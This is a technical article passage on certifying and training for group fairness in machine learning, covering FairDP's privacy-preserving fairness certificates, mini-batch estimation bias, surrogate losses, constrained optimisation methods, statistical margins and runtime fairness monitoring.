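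An engineer could compute this limit alongside the certificate with almost no extra computation, since both use the same probabilities. It would also show whether one group's rate depends more on chance than the other's. In data on contraceptive choice, Kulynych and colleagues found that models' predictions disagreed more for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. At high privacy, this difference mostly disappeared because disagreement was high for everyone.

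### The N models at the end of training

The 2025 version of FairDP tries to connect the released classifier to the average by training N models in the last round. The algorithm splits each group's batch into N slices and trains one model on each slice, all from the same starting point. To decide on an applicant, it averages the models' scores and compares the result with the threshold. The slices don't overlap, so each person's record affects only one model, and the extra models don't use extra privacy budget.

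The smaller slices make each model noisier. Each slice has b/N of the batch's b people, and dividing the same amount of noise by a number N times smaller makes it N times larger. Each model's weights therefore have noise of Nσ0, where σ0 is the value for a full batch. Averaging N scores reduces the noise by a factor of √N, to √N × σ0. With N = 10, which Tran and colleagues used when calculating the Monte Carlo error, each model has 10 times the noise of a full-batch step, and the averaged score has about 3.2 times as much. The models also differ because their slices contain different people, but the formula doesn't include this difference because it uses the average gradient of the whole batch.

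Neither factor matters at ordinary settings, since 10 times 0.000014 is only 0.00014. With more noise, using the wrong σ0 can make the certificate too low. Suppose half of group A has a normalised score of 0.5 and the other half −0.01, while half of group B has 0.01 and the other half −0.5. With σ0 = 0.001, each group's average chance of a positive decision is 0.50, so the certificate is 0. But each of the ten models has noise of 0.01, which gives the people near the threshold a 16% chance of the opposite decision. The averages are then 0.58 and 0.42, a gap of 0.16.

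Averaging scores also produces a different rule from averaging chances. The N models start from the same network and take one small step each, so their embeddings are nearly the same. Averaging their scores is therefore almost the same as averaging their last-layer weights, which gives one more model with a fixed set of weights. Suppose there are ten models with noise of 1 per weight, and everyone in A has a normalised score of 0.1 and everyone in B has −0.1. Averaged over the noise, a single model approves 54% of A and 46% of B, a gap of 0.08. The averaged score has noise of only 0.32, so the rates are 62% and 38%, a gap of 0.25. With more models at the same noise per model, the averaged score would approach the noise-free one, and the ensemble would approve all of A and none of B.

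The Monte Carlo term in the theorem applies to yet another rule. In their appendix, Tran and colleagues calculate the error from a group's share of positive decisions, averaged over the N models. Apart from the difference in σ0, this correctly estimates the noise-averaged rate of a single model, but not the approval rate of a classifier that thresholds an average score.

The reported error for demographic parity on Adult with N = 10 is about 0.00004, or 0.1% of the certificate. That is plausible when the noise is so small that all ten models make nearly the same decisions. It is far too optimistic when the noise changes many decisions, because the typical error in a group's rate can then reach 1/(2√N), or about 0.16 for ten models.

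The formula does match one rule, in which the bank picks one of the ten models at random for each applicant and uses its decision. An applicant's chance of approval would then be the share of models that approve them, and the gap under this rule would be the difference between the groups' average shares. The bank could compute this gap directly from its data, without the erf formula.

Randomised classifiers can meet fairness criteria that fixed classifiers cannot meet without becoming useless. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example with two groups and one feature that takes two values. Only two fixed classifiers satisfy demographic parity there, one that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone, and both are wrong half the time. Randomised classifiers have more options because they can approve people with any probability between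 0 and 1. The drawback is that a rejected applicant could reapply with exactly the same data and get the loan, which a bank would find hard to explain.

### Stopping at a target gap

Tran and colleagues suggest using the certificate to control training. An engineer sets a privacy budget and a maximum gap in advance, checks the budget spent and the current gap during training, and stops if either exceeds its limit. The budget spent is simple to check because it only goes up, but the gap can go up or down at every step.

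An early model that refuses everyone has an empirical certificate of 0 apart from its margin, so stopping as soon as the gap is below the target could leave the engineer with a useless model. The engineer therefore also needs a minimum accuracy, which is not one of the two limits that Tran and colleagues name.

The gap also keeps changing after accuracy has settled. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict income from US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained it 50 times, each for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy was stable from epoch 100 onwards, but the average of the two equalized-odds differences still changed a lot from one epoch to the next.

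Most of the variation came from the order in which the training examples arrived. When runs shared the same order but had different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of about 0.94. The correlation disappeared when runs shared starting weights but used different orders. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that the most recent updates largely determine a model's gap, regardless of earlier training. They also showed that someone who chooses the order of the data can set the gap almost freely within one epoch, even when training includes a method for reducing bias.

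Their models had no privacy noise and no clipping of the last layer, so the changes in FairDP may be of a different size. But if they are similar, when the certificate drops below the target depends partly on which batches came last. The certificate still applies to the model at that step, since it is calculated from that model's actual weights. The engineer should save that model, because a few more training steps can push the certificate back above the target. Checking many certificates and keeping a favourable one also weakens the statistical guarantee behind its margin.

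In FairDP, the engineer watches a certificate for an ordinary step with the full batch and then decides to stop. The algorithm produces the N models from slices only after that decision. Their ensemble is a new classifier with a different amount of noise, so it needs its own certificate.

Each check can also leak private information, because the decision to stop depends on everyone's data. Kulynych and colleagues note that keeping or discarding a privately trained model based on its accuracy breaks the original privacy guarantee, and the same holds for selecting a model by a gap computed on private data. Demelius et al. (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, warn that any tuning of training settings on private data causes additional privacy loss. That includes trying several values of the weight limit M and keeping the one with the best certificate.

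### Publishing the certificate

Tran and colleagues propose adding Laplace noise to the certificate before publishing it. The certificate isn't private on its own, because it depends on every person's embedding and on w, which includes the clipped gradients without their noise. Laplace noise comes from a distribution with a sharp peak at 0, and its scale is the average distance of a draw from 0. The standard rule sets the scale to the largest change that one person's record could make to the certificate, divided by the extra privacy budget ε′.

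The formula from Tran and colleagues sets the noise scale at 1/ε′. This is safe because one record can't change a gap between 0 and 1 by more than 1. But their experiments used ε′ = 0.1, so the scale would be 10, and a certificate of 0.04 would typically come out as a value like 7 or −12. The noise would be smaller than 0.1 in size only 1% of the time. Their reported certificates are close to the measured gaps, so the experiments probably used much less noise than the formula requires.

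The natural correction is to divide by the group's size, n, because one person can directly change the group's average by at most 1/n. For the 16,192 women in Adult, the smaller of the two groups, a scale of 1/(n × 0.1) is about 0.0006, which would hardly affect the certificate.

That scale is too small to guarantee privacy, however, because a person in the current batch also affects the average indirectly. Their clipped gradient shifts w, which changes everyone else's chance of approval. For two groups and σ = 1, one person can shift a normalised score by up to about 0.7 times σ0, which changes the chance of approval by up to 28 percentage points for somebody near the threshold. If everyone in a group were that close to the threshold, one record could change the group's average by 0.28, far more than 1/16,192. At ordinary settings hardly anyone is that close, but differential privacy has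 to hold for every possible dataset.

A bank can avoid the problem by dropping w and counting the released model's approvals in each group. The released model already has noise in its weights. With the model fixed, one record changes one group's rate by at most 1/n, and the scale of 0.0006 is enough. The count also gives the gap of the model the bank uses, so there is no need to average over noise.

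Even then, the published number needs an adjustment before it can serve as an upper limit, because Laplace noise is negative half the time and would lower the certificate in those cases. Adding 2.3 times the noise scale reduces the chance that the published number is below the original certificate to 5%. This allowance is 0.0014 for a scale of 0.0006 and 23 for a scale of 10.

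## How are group rates estimated from mini-batches?

FairDP's empirical certificate requires a pass through all the training data. Doing that at every step would take too much computation for most fair-training methods, so they estimate each group's positive rate from the mini-batch already loaded to compute the loss. They use the estimate in a penalty or constraint that pushes the weights towards a smaller gap between the groups' rates.

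### Noise that looks like a gap

Suppose a model approves exactly 20% of group A and 20% of group B, so the true demographic parity gap is 0. A batch with 64 people from each group might contain 15 approvals in A and 10 in B, which gives a gap of 0.08. In the next batch, B might be ahead. The signed differences average out to 0 over many batches, but the gap is an absolute value, and absolute values can't cancel. If both groups have the true rate p, the average batch gap is about

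√(2/π) × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group in the batch. In the example this is 0.80 × 0.071, or about 0.056.

The bias grows with the number of groups because the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. With ten groups of 64 people, all with a true rate of 0.20, the average batch gap is about 0.15. If the ten groups share a batch of 128, it is about 0.34. The bias shrinks when the true gap is large, because the difference then rarely has the wrong sign. For true rates of 0.25 and 0.15 and 64 people per group, the average batch gap is 0.105, close to the true 0.10. The bias therefore matters most late in training, when the gap is nearly closed.

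A penalty on the batch gap also penalises this noise, which a model can reduce without becoming fairer. If the model approved 5% of each group instead of 20%, the average batch gap would fall from 0.056 to 0.031, though the true gap is 0 in both cases.

Engineers who lack memory for large batches often add up the gradients of several small batches before each update. *FairNVT* (2026) does this when training fair image classifiers, and notes that it steadies the update but that each fairness loss still comes from a small batch. In the example above, averaging the gaps of four batches with 16 people per group gives about 0.11, while one batch with 64 per group gives 0.056.

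It is less clear how much this matters for the finished model. *FairNVT*'s results hardly changed with smaller batches when the two groups made up 57% and 43% of the data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared batch sizes on seven datasets. Larger batches were associated with smaller equalized-odds gaps on CelebA and Waterbirds, but with larger gaps on HAM10000 and Fitz17k. The paper calls the effect minor and recommends tuning other settings first.

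### Missing groups and uneven batches

A group that makes up 1% of the training data is absent from 28% of random batches of 128. If a fifth of the group has a positive label, 77% of batches contain none of the group's positive examples, so the equality of opportunity gap can't be computed or penalised on those batches.

Drawing a fixed number of people from each group solves this. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) proved in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* that it also makes the gradient of the signed difference between the groups' average outputs unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over random batches.

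Keeping each group's share the same across batches matters even if every batch has a gap of 0. Suppose one batch has 80 people from A and 20 from B, and the model approves 90% of both groups. The next has 20 from A and 80 from B, and the model approves 10% of both. Over the two batches, the model approves 74% of A and 26% of B.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, put a limit on this effect. If every batch has a gap below ε, the gap over all batches is at most

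ε + Δ × R × (1/s + 1/(1 − s))

where s is group A's overall share, Δ is the largest difference between its share in any batch and s, and R is the largest group rate in any batch. If A makes up half the data and between 45% and 55% of each batch, and no rate exceeds 0.5, the extra term is 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.10. It is 0 if A's share is the same in every batch.

### Choosing who is in the batch

Instead of adding a penalty, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, change how often each group appears in the batches. For equality of opportunity, let λ be the share of the batch that comes from people in A with a positive label. Positive-labelled people in B get the rest of the positives' usual share. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the model's errors on the two sets:

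- if the model makes more errors on A, λ rises by a small step α;
- if it makes more errors on B, λ falls by α.

In the loan example, 40% of the applicants are repayers from A, 30% are repayers from B, and 30% would default. The model approves 90% of A's repayers and 80% of B's. With α = 0.01, the next epoch's batches contain 39% repayers from A and 31% from B, so B's repayers have slightly more weight in training. One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is right.

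Equalized odds and demographic parity require two such shares, and the algorithm adjusts the one associated with the larger disparity. Roh and colleagues proved that the rule gets within α of the best value, but their proof covers only a single share and assumes conditions that neural networks may not meet.

On COMPAS, the method reduced the equality-of-opportunity disparity on test data from 0.239 to 0.022, with accuracy unchanged at 68.1%. On Adult, it reduced the demographic parity disparity from 0.125 to 0.010, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%. Each disparity is the largest distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, so with two groups, the gap between their rates can be up to twice the disparity.

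### Remembering earlier batches

A running average also makes the rates less noisy. After each batch, the method updates its stored rate for each group:

stored rate ← (1 − β) × stored rate + β × batch rate

With β = 0.1, the stored rate has about the same noise as a rate computed from one batch 19 times larger. In the first example, this reduces the average spurious gap from 0.056 to 0.013. But the stored rate includes decisions by earlier versions of the model. If the true rate jumps from 0.20 to 0.30, the stored rate is only about 0.265 ten batches later. This delay could matter, because Ganesh and colleagues found that the most recent updates largely determine a model's gap.

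### Smooth stand-ins for decisions

Gradient descent also can't use the count of approvals directly. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes anyone's decision, so the count's gradient is 0 nearly everywhere. Methods therefore replace each decision with a continuous function of the person's score, called a surrogate or relaxation. Popular choices are the score itself, its covariance with group membership, and the hinge, which replaces negative scores with 0.

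Suppose four people in group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. The model approves everyone with a score above 0.

| Quantity averaged over the group | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (1 or 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid of 5 × score | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.49 |

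The covariance is also 0, because it equals the difference in average scores multiplied by the two groups' shares of the data. A method that uses any of the first three stand-ins would treat this model as perfectly fair, although its gap is 0.50.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that this happens with several published methods. Adding the same number to everyone's score can't change the difference in average scores, but it can change the gap a lot. In the example, adding 1.5 to every score leaves A's approval rate at 75% and raises B's to 100%. Lohaus and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult with a limit on the average-score difference. Tightening the limit reduced the gap for simple models but had no effect for complex ones, which they explain can meet the limit by changing a few people's scores.

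One earlier method guaranteed a limit on the real gap by combining an upper and a lower surrogate. But on a small dataset that Lohaus and colleagues built, no classifier met the method's constraints unless the guaranteed limit was above 1.13, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

SearchFair uses a signed penalty, which favours one group more as its weight increases. The real gap between the groups provably changes continuously with this weight. If the gap favours group A at one end of the weight range and group B at the other, it must be 0 at some weight in between, which a search can find. Each weight the search tries requires training a new model.

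Later papers mostly changed the stand-in. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced the problem to people with scores far from the threshold, such as the −3 and the 3 in the example. They recommend functions that stay between 0 and 1, so that no one can count for more than one decision. Khatti and colleagues use very steep functions of this kind and make the fairness limit a hard constraint instead of a penalty. They tested this on Adult and a law school dataset, limiting the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. With an ordinary sigmoid, the ratio was far from the requested value. After they multiplied the scores by 50, it was nearly equal to that value. Their main experiments use the full dataset at every step, which avoids the batch noise described above.

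Khatti and colleagues also give a theorem, adapted from Yao and colleagues. If everyone's stand-in is within γ of 0 or 1, the real gap on the data is at most the stand-in gap plus γ. That limit is slightly too low. In the last row of the table, γ is 0.0067, so the theorem's limit is 0.497, but the real gap is 0.50. The stand-in can be too low by γ in one group and too high by γ in the other. The correct limit is

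(stand-in gap + γ) / (1 − γ)

which is 0.50 here. The difference hardly matters when γ is small, but the theorem also requires that nobody has a score close to the threshold. An engineer can check this only once the model exists, and could then simply count its decisions.

### A separate weight for each constraint

With a penalty, someone has to decide how much fairness counts compared with accuracy. Lagrangian training adjusts this during training by giving each constraint its own weight, called a multiplier. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* alternates two updates:

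- at each batch, the weights θ take a gradient step on the loss plus the sum of λ_i × |violation i in the batch|;
- after each epoch, λ_i rises by a step size s times |violation i on all the training data|, up to a maximum.

In the loan example, equalized odds gives four constraints. The model approves 90% of A's repayers, compared with 85.7% of all repayers, a violation of 0.043. The violation is 0.057 for B's repayers, 0.267 for A's defaulters, and 0.133 for B's defaulters. If the multipliers start at 0 and s = 1, each multiplier equals its constraint's violation after the first epoch, so the constraint on A's defaulters has about six times the weight of the one on A's repayers.

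The pass over all the data makes the multipliers much less noisy than the batch rates, but the multipliers can only rise because their update adds an absolute value. The paper also has a private version of the method, which adds noise to both updates to protect people's group membership. The noise in the weight update is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the size of the smallest group in the batch, so it is 11 times as large with 10 people in that group as with 100.

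Other methods split the limit |A − B| ≤ δ into two signed constraints, A − B ≤ δ and B − A ≤ δ, each with its own multiplier. This avoids the absolute value, so batch noise averages out over the updates, and a multiplier can fall again once the model meets the corresponding constraint.

Troxell and colleagues also use a multiplier when the model makes its decisions. Their network ends in a layer that replaces a batch's outputs with the closest set of outputs whose group averages differ by at most ε. This is too strict for tiny batches, because in a batch with one person from each group, the two would need nearly equal outputs. For small batches they therefore use a penalty whose multiplier rises when a batch exceeds ε and falls when it doesn't. They prove that the average batch gap falls to at most ε in the long run, but give no limit for any particular number of batches. The limit applies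 to average outputs, not approvals, so approval rates can still differ by more than ε. A person's result also depends on who else is in the batch.

### Removing the bias with a min-max problem

Squaring the gap instead of taking its absolute value doesn't remove the bias. In the example with two rates of 0.20, the average squared batch gap is 0.005 and the true one is 0. But for any number g,

g² = the maximum over w of (2wg − w²)

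and the maximum is at w = g. If w is fixed, the expression in brackets contains g without a square, so replacing g with a noisy batch value gives the right answer on average. Training can therefore keep w as an extra variable, updating it to raise the expression while the model's weights lower it.

*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a penalty called exponential Rényi mutual information. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the penalty equals the squared demographic parity gap times (A's share × B's share) / (overall rate × (1 − overall rate)). In the loan example, this is 0.06² × 0.25/0.206, or 0.0044. The penalty is 0 only if the groups' rates are equal. Versions of it cover the other two gaps.

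Their algorithm, FERMI, keeps one number w for each combination of group r and decision j. At each batch it makes two updates:

- the model's weights take a gradient step on the loss plus λ times the rewritten penalty, with w fixed;
- each w rises by 2λη × ( share of the batch in r with decision j / √(r's share of the data) − w × share of the batch with decision j ).

Here η is a step size. The algorithm computes each group's share of the data once, from the whole dataset, before training starts. Like the running average, each w carries information from earlier batches, but the theory accounts for w being out of date. Lowy and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges for any batch size, even 1, to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is close to 0. The theorem doesn't limit the gap at that point, and the gap also depends on the penalty weight λ that the engineer chooses.

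In tests of logistic regression on Adult with batches of 1 to 64 people, FERMI did nearly as well with batches of 4 as with the full dataset. With batches of 1, the three competing methods were no better than replacing a random share of predictions with the more common label. However, FERMI computes the rates from the model's predicted probabilities rather than its actual decisions. These rates match decisions drawn at random with those probabilities, but if the bank approves everyone above a threshold, the real gap can be larger, as in the sigmoid row of the table.

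In *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn (2022) add noise to both updates to protect people's group membership, and prove that the algorithm still converges with mini-batches. According to the paper, earlier methods for private and fair training had no such proof.

### A benchmark on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compares several constrained methods on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One experiment uses 17,917 people from Oklahoma in two groups, white and non-white. The constraint limits the difference between the groups' average losses, again a stand-in for the gap, to 0.005. To estimate this difference, the methods sample the same number of people from each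 group.

The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) uses multipliers plus a penalty on the squared violation. It avoids the bias from squaring by multiplying two estimates of the violation from separate samples. SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps the weights near their recent average. Switching Subgradient takes a step to reduce the loss if the estimated violation is small, and to reduce the violation otherwise. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem on each of four batches: one of size 1, one of random size, and the two halves of that random-size batch. It combines the four solutions so that the bias cancels. The baselines are ordinary training and training with a fairness penalty from the Fairret software library.

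The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. The paper defines both fairness measures so that, with two groups, each is half the corresponding gap, with equalized odds averaged over the two true labels.

| Method | Demographic parity measure | Equalized odds measure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.209 |
| Fairret penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.211 |
| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.244 |
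| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.239 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.212 |

ALM and SSL-ALM reduced both fairness measures but lost some accuracy. Switching Subgradient came closest of all the methods to meeting the constraint on the losses, which stood in for fairness, and met it almost perfectly. Yet its fairness measures were slightly worse than those of ordinary training.

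A second experiment groups people in Virginia by five marital statuses and limits how far each group's loss may be from the average to 0.05. Ordinary training exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a penalty kept every group within the limit on the training data, but divorced people eventually exceeded it on the test data. SSL-ALM, Switching Subgradient and Stochastic Ghost kept within the limits and were less sensitive to their settings than the penalty method. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for problems like these, where the constraints are estimated from samples and the networks aren't smooth functions. FERMI's proof doesn't cover them because it assumes smooth functions and uses a penalty instead of a constraint.

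### Steering without a bound

Mini-batch estimates are accurate enough to guide training. Training takes thousands of small steps, so the noise in any one step matters little if the steps go in the right direction on average. Fixed group shares and the min-max form help ensure that they do.

A batch estimate of the gap is too high on average, but it can still fall well below the true gap, so it is not an upper limit. If the true rates are 0.25 and 0.15, the estimated gap from a batch with 64 people per group is below the true 0.10 about half the time, and below 0.02 about one time in ten, from sampling noise alone. Larger samples reduce this noise, but an upper limit also needs a margin for the remaining error, and that margin has to be valid for a model trained partly on the same people's data.

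## When does a running estimate count as a guarantee?

Tran and colleagues take their margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose n people come independently from one group, and each contributes a number between 0 and 1, such as a decision or a chance of approval. The probability that their average is too low by more than m is at most e^(−2nm²), and the same holds for an average that is too high. Setting the total of the two to δ and solving for m gives

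m = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Quadrupling the number of people halves the margin. The error probability δ has much less effect. Lowering it from 5% to 1% widens the margin by only 20%.

The table gives the margins for everyone in the Adult income data at δ = 0.05. Segal and colleagues list women with a positive label as 3.62% of the 48,842 people, or about 1,770.

| Rate among | Women | Men | Margin, women | Margin, men | Sum |
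|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16,192 | 32,650 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Positive label | 1,770 | 9,920 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Negative label | 14,420 | 22,730 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

The certificate adds the two margins together, so a model with a measured equality-of-opportunity gap of 0 would get a certificate of 0.046. It is that large mostly because so few women in the data have high incomes.

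Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing its group's true rate, so both contain the true rates with probability at least 90%. A bank that publishes both rates and wants 95% confidence in the pair needs δ = 0.025 per group, which raises the sums for the first two rows to 0.020 and 0.050.

The sums in the table already give a 95% upper limit on the gap alone. That limit can be too low only if the sample understates the higher true rate or overstates the lower one by more than the margin of error, and each of these errors has a probability of at most 2.5%. The limit holds for any number of groups, because only the groups with the highest and lowest true rates matter. It also holds for the larger of the two equalized-odds differences.

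If the bank publishes limits on two gaps and wants both to hold, it has to split the 5%. An uneven split widens the margins only slightly. With 1% for demographic parity and 4% for equalized odds, the margins are 0.022 and 0.047.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for a rate of 50%, where samples vary most, so its margin is wider than necessary for rates near 0% or 100%. If the model approves 10% of the 1,770 women, an exact interval based on the binomial distribution has a margin of about 0.014, compared with 0.032 from Hoeffding's inequality.

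### People the model has already seen

The inequality applies only if the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, but FairDP's certificate uses the data the model was trained on. In the extreme case, a model could memorise the training data, approve exactly half of each group there, and then approve every new man and no new woman. Its certificate on Adult would be 0.018, but its true gap would be 1.

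Laakom and colleagues derived limits on this kind of fairness overfitting, defined as the average difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the training data. Their limits depend on the mutual information I between the model and its training data, which measures how much the finished weights reveal about the people in the data. In the simplest case, the limit for demographic parity is about

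√(n/2) × ( 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2) ) × √I

where n is the size of the training set and n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. For a given n, the limit is smallest when the groups are equally large. For equalized odds, where they add the differences for the two labels, it is

√(2n) × √I / (n_min + 2)

where n_min is the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

For Adult, the first formula gives a limit of 0.014 × √I for demographic parity, and the second gives 0.18 × √I for equalized odds. The demographic parity limit reaches 1 when the weights carry about 4,800 nats of information about the data (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The equalized odds limit reaches 1 at only 32 nats because n_min is just 1,770.

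Nobody can compute I in practice for the weights of a large network, so Laakom and colleagues also analysed an experiment that draws people in pairs and flips a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into training. If the model overfits, its gaps on the chosen and unchosen people reveal the coin flips. How much they reveal is much easier to estimate than I. In tests on COMPAS, with 1,050 training runs for each point in their graphs, the limits calculated this way stayed above the measured overfitting and rose and fell with it.

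These limits explain overfitting but don't certify a bank's model, because they describe an average over many training runs and datasets. The computable version also needs those runs. The definition includes some sampling noise, because it compares the training gap with the average gap in a new sample of the same size. If a model's true approval rate is 50% in both of two groups, samples of 250 new people, split equally between the groups, would show an average gap of about 0.05.

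Since the formula favours equal groups, Laakom and colleagues drew half of every batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS and gender as the protected attribute, this reduced the test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 for one fairness penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. The theorem doesn't really predict these gains, because n_A and n_B are counts in the training set, which balanced batches leave unchanged. One possible explanation is that equal batches make the penalty itself more accurate.

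### Does privacy make the training data safe to reuse?

Tran and colleagues defend their use of training data by pointing to the stability of private training. They rely on a result from *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a model is trained on a dataset that includes Anna, then trained again with Anna replaced by a stranger from the same group. Privacy limits how much the replacement can change the model's chance of approving Anna. Since Anna is not in the second dataset, this means that, on average, the model's decisions about people it trained on must be much like its decisions about new people.

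Kulynych and colleagues proved that the two approval rates differ by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

where ε is the privacy budget and δ is the small allowance in the definition of differential privacy. The limit applies to each group separately, whatever its size, as long as the training data include at least one member. A gap involves two rates, so the limit doubles.

Kulynych and colleagues define privacy by replacing one record, while Tran and colleagues define it by adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a FairDP budget of 0.5 counts as a budget of 1 in the formula. The last column of the table includes this correction.

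| Privacy budget | Limit for one group's rate | Limit for the gap | Limit for the gap, FairDP's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |

FairDP's experiments used privacy budgets from 0.5 to 2. Even at 0.5, the privacy guarantee alone allows the true gap to exceed the training gap by up to 0.92, about 50 times the sampling margin for demographic parity on Adult. That excess would be about as small as the margin only at a budget of 0.01.

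The formula also describes an average over all the datasets that could have been drawn, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Kulynych and colleagues give an example in which a training method always produces a nearly useless classifier with a true error of about 50%. Its training error is 0% half the time and 100% the other half. The average training error is 50%, so the method generalises perfectly by this definition, but a training error of 0% is no evidence that the model is good.

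A stronger proven bound limits the average size of the error, so positive and negative errors can't cancel out. This bound is four times as large, and converting it to a 95% confidence bound multiplies it by another 20. With a budget of 0.02 and at least 20,000 people, the resulting limit is 0.8 for a single rate.

In practice, private training overfits much less than these limits allow. Kulynych and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, and compared training and test accuracy for blond men, the group with the worst results. The two accuracies were far apart with ordinary training but close with private training, where the difference grew as the privacy budget rose. This makes it plausible that FairDP's training gaps are near its true gaps, although the experiment measured accuracy, not approval rates. But the 95% confidence that Tran and colleagues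 attach to the certificate doesn't follow from either the limits or this experiment.

Stability also doesn't help if future applicants come from a different population, because it concerns new people drawn from the same population as the training data.

### Checking more than once

Held-out data solve the problem of reuse for only one check. If a bank checks its model on the same held-out people 1,000 times during training and stops as soon as the certificate drops below its target, it is more likely to stop at a certificate that is too low. The chance that this final certificate is wrong can therefore be far above 5%.

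The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of checks, which statisticians call a union bound. If each of the 1,000 checks has an error probability of at most 0.00005, the probability of any error is at most 5%. The logarithm in the margin rises from ln(40) = 3.7 to ln(40,000) = 10.6, so the margin grows by a factor of √(10.6/3.7), or about 1.7. With a held-out set the size of Adult's, the margin would grow from 0.018 to 0.031 for demographic parity and from 0.046 to 0.078 for equality of opportunity.

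This works only if the engineer would have trained the same models without the held-out data. That is true if the engineer only decides when to stop. It is also true if the engineer changes the settings after every failed check, as long as the check returns only "pass" or "fail". Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the held-out data can't influence which models come next. An engineer who sees the actual gaps and adjusts the settings in response loses this protection, because the held-out data could then lead to many more possible models.

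Splitting the held-out data in two often gives a narrower margin than correcting for repeated checks. The engineer can look at one half as often as necessary and use the other half only once, on the final model. Halving the sample widens the margin by a factor of 1.41, compared with 1.7 for the correction, and is the better option whenever there are more than 40 checks. Reserving 80% of the held-out people for the final check widens the margin by only 12%.

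An engineer who doesn't know the number of checks in advance can give check k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however long training lasts. The margin is then 1.09 times the usual one at the first check and 2.2 times at the thousandth.

### Limits that hold at every moment

Repeated checks after training differ from those during training because the model stays the same while new applicants arrive every day. A regulator might want to know the fairness gap at any time.

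*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents runtime monitors, programs that process a sequence of decisions, such as a bank's loan approvals, and update an interval for the fairness gap after each one. A pointwise monitor's interval has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment chosen in advance. With a uniform monitor, there is a 95% chance that the interval contains the true gap at every moment, including all future ones. A regulator who wants to act the first time the interval crosses a legal limit needs the uniform guarantee.

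A uniform interval is wider, but not by much. One standard formula for the margin of a rate after n people is

√( (n/4 + r) × ln( (n/4 + r) / (r δ²) ) ) / n

where r is a number chosen in advance to make the interval narrowest around a particular sample size. The table uses r = 510, which suits a sample about as large as the women in Adult.

| People observed | Margin for one check | Margin valid at all times | Ratio |
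|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 1.62 |
| 16,192 | 0.0107 | 0.0119 | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 | 1.17 |

Henzinger and colleagues use related methods for systems in which each event can depend on the one before. If the monitor can't observe every relevant variable, such as applicants' credit scores, they also need to assume that the system has run long enough to reach a steady state, and to know a limit on how long past events influence it. In their experiments on lending and college admissions, an update took less than a millisecond.

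Decisions can also change the population. If a bank approves many people in a poorer group who then default, the group's credit scores fall, and a policy that was fair at first widens the difference between the groups. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) monitors this difference in average credit scores. The method requires a known rule for how each event changes the average. For example, if a default lowers the borrower's score by one point, the average of a group of N people falls by 1/N. The monitor uses this rule to correct old observations for later changes. However, the intervals are only pointwise, meaning each one is valid at a single fixed time, so a regulator who waits for the first alarm would have too high a chance of a false alarm.

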